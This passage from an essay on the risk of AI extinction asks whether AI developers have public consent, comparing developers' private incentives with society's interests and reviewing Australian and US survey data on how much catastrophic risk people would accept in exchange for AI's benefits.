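The companies have not filled the gap themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gives one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about what level of risk is acceptable, and 0% for justifying any departure from the risk levels that other industries tolerate.

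By the autumn of 2026, AI had become an issue in American elections. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that data centres had become prominent in major races. But people voting on data centres are not really voting on the risk of extinction, and elections combine dozens of issues. The United States also has only about 4% of the world's people, so even a clear result there would be little evidence of what the other 96% would accept.

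One reply is that nobody held a referendum on the steam engine, the car or the internet, and most people are glad to have them. These examples show that a technology can turn out well without consent, but not that asking would have been wrong. People also had time to change the rules for those technologies after seeing the damage. The first nuclear test is a closer precedent for risking everyone's lives without asking, and few people would recommend making decisions that way.

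A better reply is that delay needs justifying too. Someone dying of cancer has not agreed to wait ten years for a treatment, and if the treatment would have worked, the delay is as irreversible for that patient as extinction would be. Häggström's demand for democratic agreement is compatible with this reply, because an election can also take the patient's interests into account. But neither release nor a pause will ever have everyone's consent, so opponents of AI cannot treat lack of consent as a decisive objection to release while ignoring it when they call for a pause.

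Even so, voters can end a pause that turns out to be a mistake, though too late for some patients, whereas no voters would be left to reconsider a release that killed everyone.

### The private sum and the public sum

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why developers may take more risk than is good for society, even if they badly want humanity to survive and would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. A person who takes the risk gets much of the private benefit, but most of the harm from extinction falls on others.

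Suppose a release would earn an executive $1 million, and the executive values their own life at $10 million and places no value on anyone else's. The executive would break even if the chance of the release killing everyone were 1/(1 + 10), or 1 in 11. If the executive also values the lives of ten friends and relatives at $10 million each, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 111. For the American public, the recent improvement in AI justified a yearly risk of only about 1 in 93,000. A release with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone would therefore be worth it to the executive, although the risk is more than ninety times what the public's benefits could justify.

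AI Impacts gives the example of someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet built, who thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that will threaten humanity. Calling off the project would badly damage their career, so stopping would seem worthwhile only if they valued humanity's future at least a hundred times as much as their career. Customers face a smaller version of the same choice. A person may believe that AI lawyers are gradually taking power away from humans and still hire one for $100, because a human lawyer costs $10,000 and a single client makes almost no difference.

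Competition makes restraint even less attractive. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, holding back removes only a tenth of the risk, and the highest risk the executive will accept rises roughly tenfold. Each company might then release a model even though they would all prefer that nobody did. A company gives up much less by slowing down if its rivals have to do the same, which may help explain why, as AP reported, leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

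A company's own calculation also leaves out some benefits. Users get billions of dollars more value from AI than they pay for, and the companies receive none of that surplus. If the risk were tiny, a company might even hold back a product that would benefit society overall. At a yearly risk of 1%, though, the deaths left out of the company's calculation far outweigh the omitted benefits. Someone outside the company therefore has to weigh the risks and benefits to everyone, whatever the result.

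### What people say they would accept

Very few surveys ask people directly how much risk they would accept for AI's possible benefits. The best recent one is the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which questioned 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) summarises the survey's questions rather than quoting them. Half of respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years.

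These answers are far more cautious than calculations based on life expectancy. Half of the respondents turned down 20 years of life and a stable climate to avoid a risk that would shorten the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by about five months. Bostrom's simplest timing model also favors launching now over waiting, the opposite of the respondents' answer. With his figures, launching now at a 5% risk gives people another 1,330 years on average, while waiting ten years for a 0.5% risk gives them about 1,094. But the respondents were not promised 1,400-year lives, and they may reasonably have cared about their children or humanity's survival as well as their own remaining years.

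Häggström suspected that most ordinary people would reject a 1% risk even for the chance to live to 1,000. The Australian figures partly support him, since half refused a smaller benefit at that risk, but they are also some evidence that the public is divided.

Noetel's headline comes from a different question, in which 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying kills about 150 people a year, and he calculates from forecasters' estimates that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier, comparable to five Dreamliners crashing every day. That would average about 600,000 deaths a year, though in most years an AI catastrophe would kill nobody. People who say AI should be as safe as flying may also be thinking of faulty advice rather than extinction, and it is easy to demand safety when the question doesn't mention what they would have to give up.

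In other surveys, people judged whether AI does more harm than good overall. The Australian figures in the table come from Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) and *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Safe AI Campaign. For the American polls, HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports Quinnipiac University's results, Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports Gallup's, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports Ipsos's.

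| Poll | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | 3,543 Australian adults | AI "creates more problems than it solves" | 65% |
| Safe AI Campaign, early 2026 | Australians | The risks of AI outweigh the benefits | 46% |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | 1,397 US adults | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% |
| Bentley University and Gallup, 2026 | US adults | AI does more harm than good | Nearly 40% |
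| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | AI is bad for society | 57% |

Two Australian surveys taken within four months of each other differ by 19 percentage points, so the wording probably matters a good deal. Roy Morgan's respondents chose between two statements, and the other 35% said AI "solves more problems than it creates". None of the questions separates extinction from lost jobs, or convenience from medicine, so someone who thinks AI does more harm than good may only be objecting to fake videos.

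The Ipsos poll comes closest to covering both the risk and the everyday benefits. It found that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, and 34% saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. Half said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. One would expect this gap if many people enjoy the benefits and worry about harms that affect everyone.

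Some people who think AI might destroy humanity still do not want to pause its development. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 US adults from mid-September, in which 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. In the same survey, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. So at least 15% of adults saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity and did not choose a pause. In the same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found, in a survey of 2,051 adults, that Americans wanted AI to slow down but very few wanted to stop it. Most thought the country needed AI to compete and that it could lead to medical breakthroughs.

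People may also say they expect extinction without treating it as a real possibility. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity to extinction, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some may feel there is nothing they can do. Others may be expressing general unease, and their answers about small probabilities could change greatly with the format of the question, as happened in earlier surveys of extinction risk.

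Such survey answers cannot show what level of risk is right, since a majority can be misinformed or unfair to a minority. But they make it hard for a company to claim that the public has tacitly accepted the risk by using its products. In the Quinnipiac survey, only 27% had never used AI, so many of the 55% who expected it to do more harm than good in their lives must have been users. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to whatever risk comes with the next model.
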